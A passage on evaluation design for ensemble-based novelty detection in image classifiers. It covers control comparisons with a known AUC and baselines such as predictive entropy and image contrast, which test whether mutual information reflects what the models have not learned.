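Two control comparisons have a known correct answer. The first splits the held-out familiar inputs into two random halves and puts one half through the same resizing and compression as the novel images. The AUC should be near 0.5, and if it isn't, the processing is producing part of the result. The second compares training items with held-out items from the same source, which shows how much the score depends on the model having seen an item in training.

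MI should also have to outperform simpler scores on the same inputs. Comparing it with predictive entropy from the same models would show whether subtracting the average entropy helps, and the results are worth reporting separately for clear and ambiguous familiar inputs. An image's average brightness or contrast is a useful third score because it doesn't depend on the classes. If contrast alone separates house numbers from photographs with an AUC of 0.9, an AUC of 0.9 for MI on that test is weak evidence that the models' disagreement reflects what they haven't learned. The comparison should be repeated with several independently trained sets of models, since a lead that reverses after retraining is specific to one set of networks.
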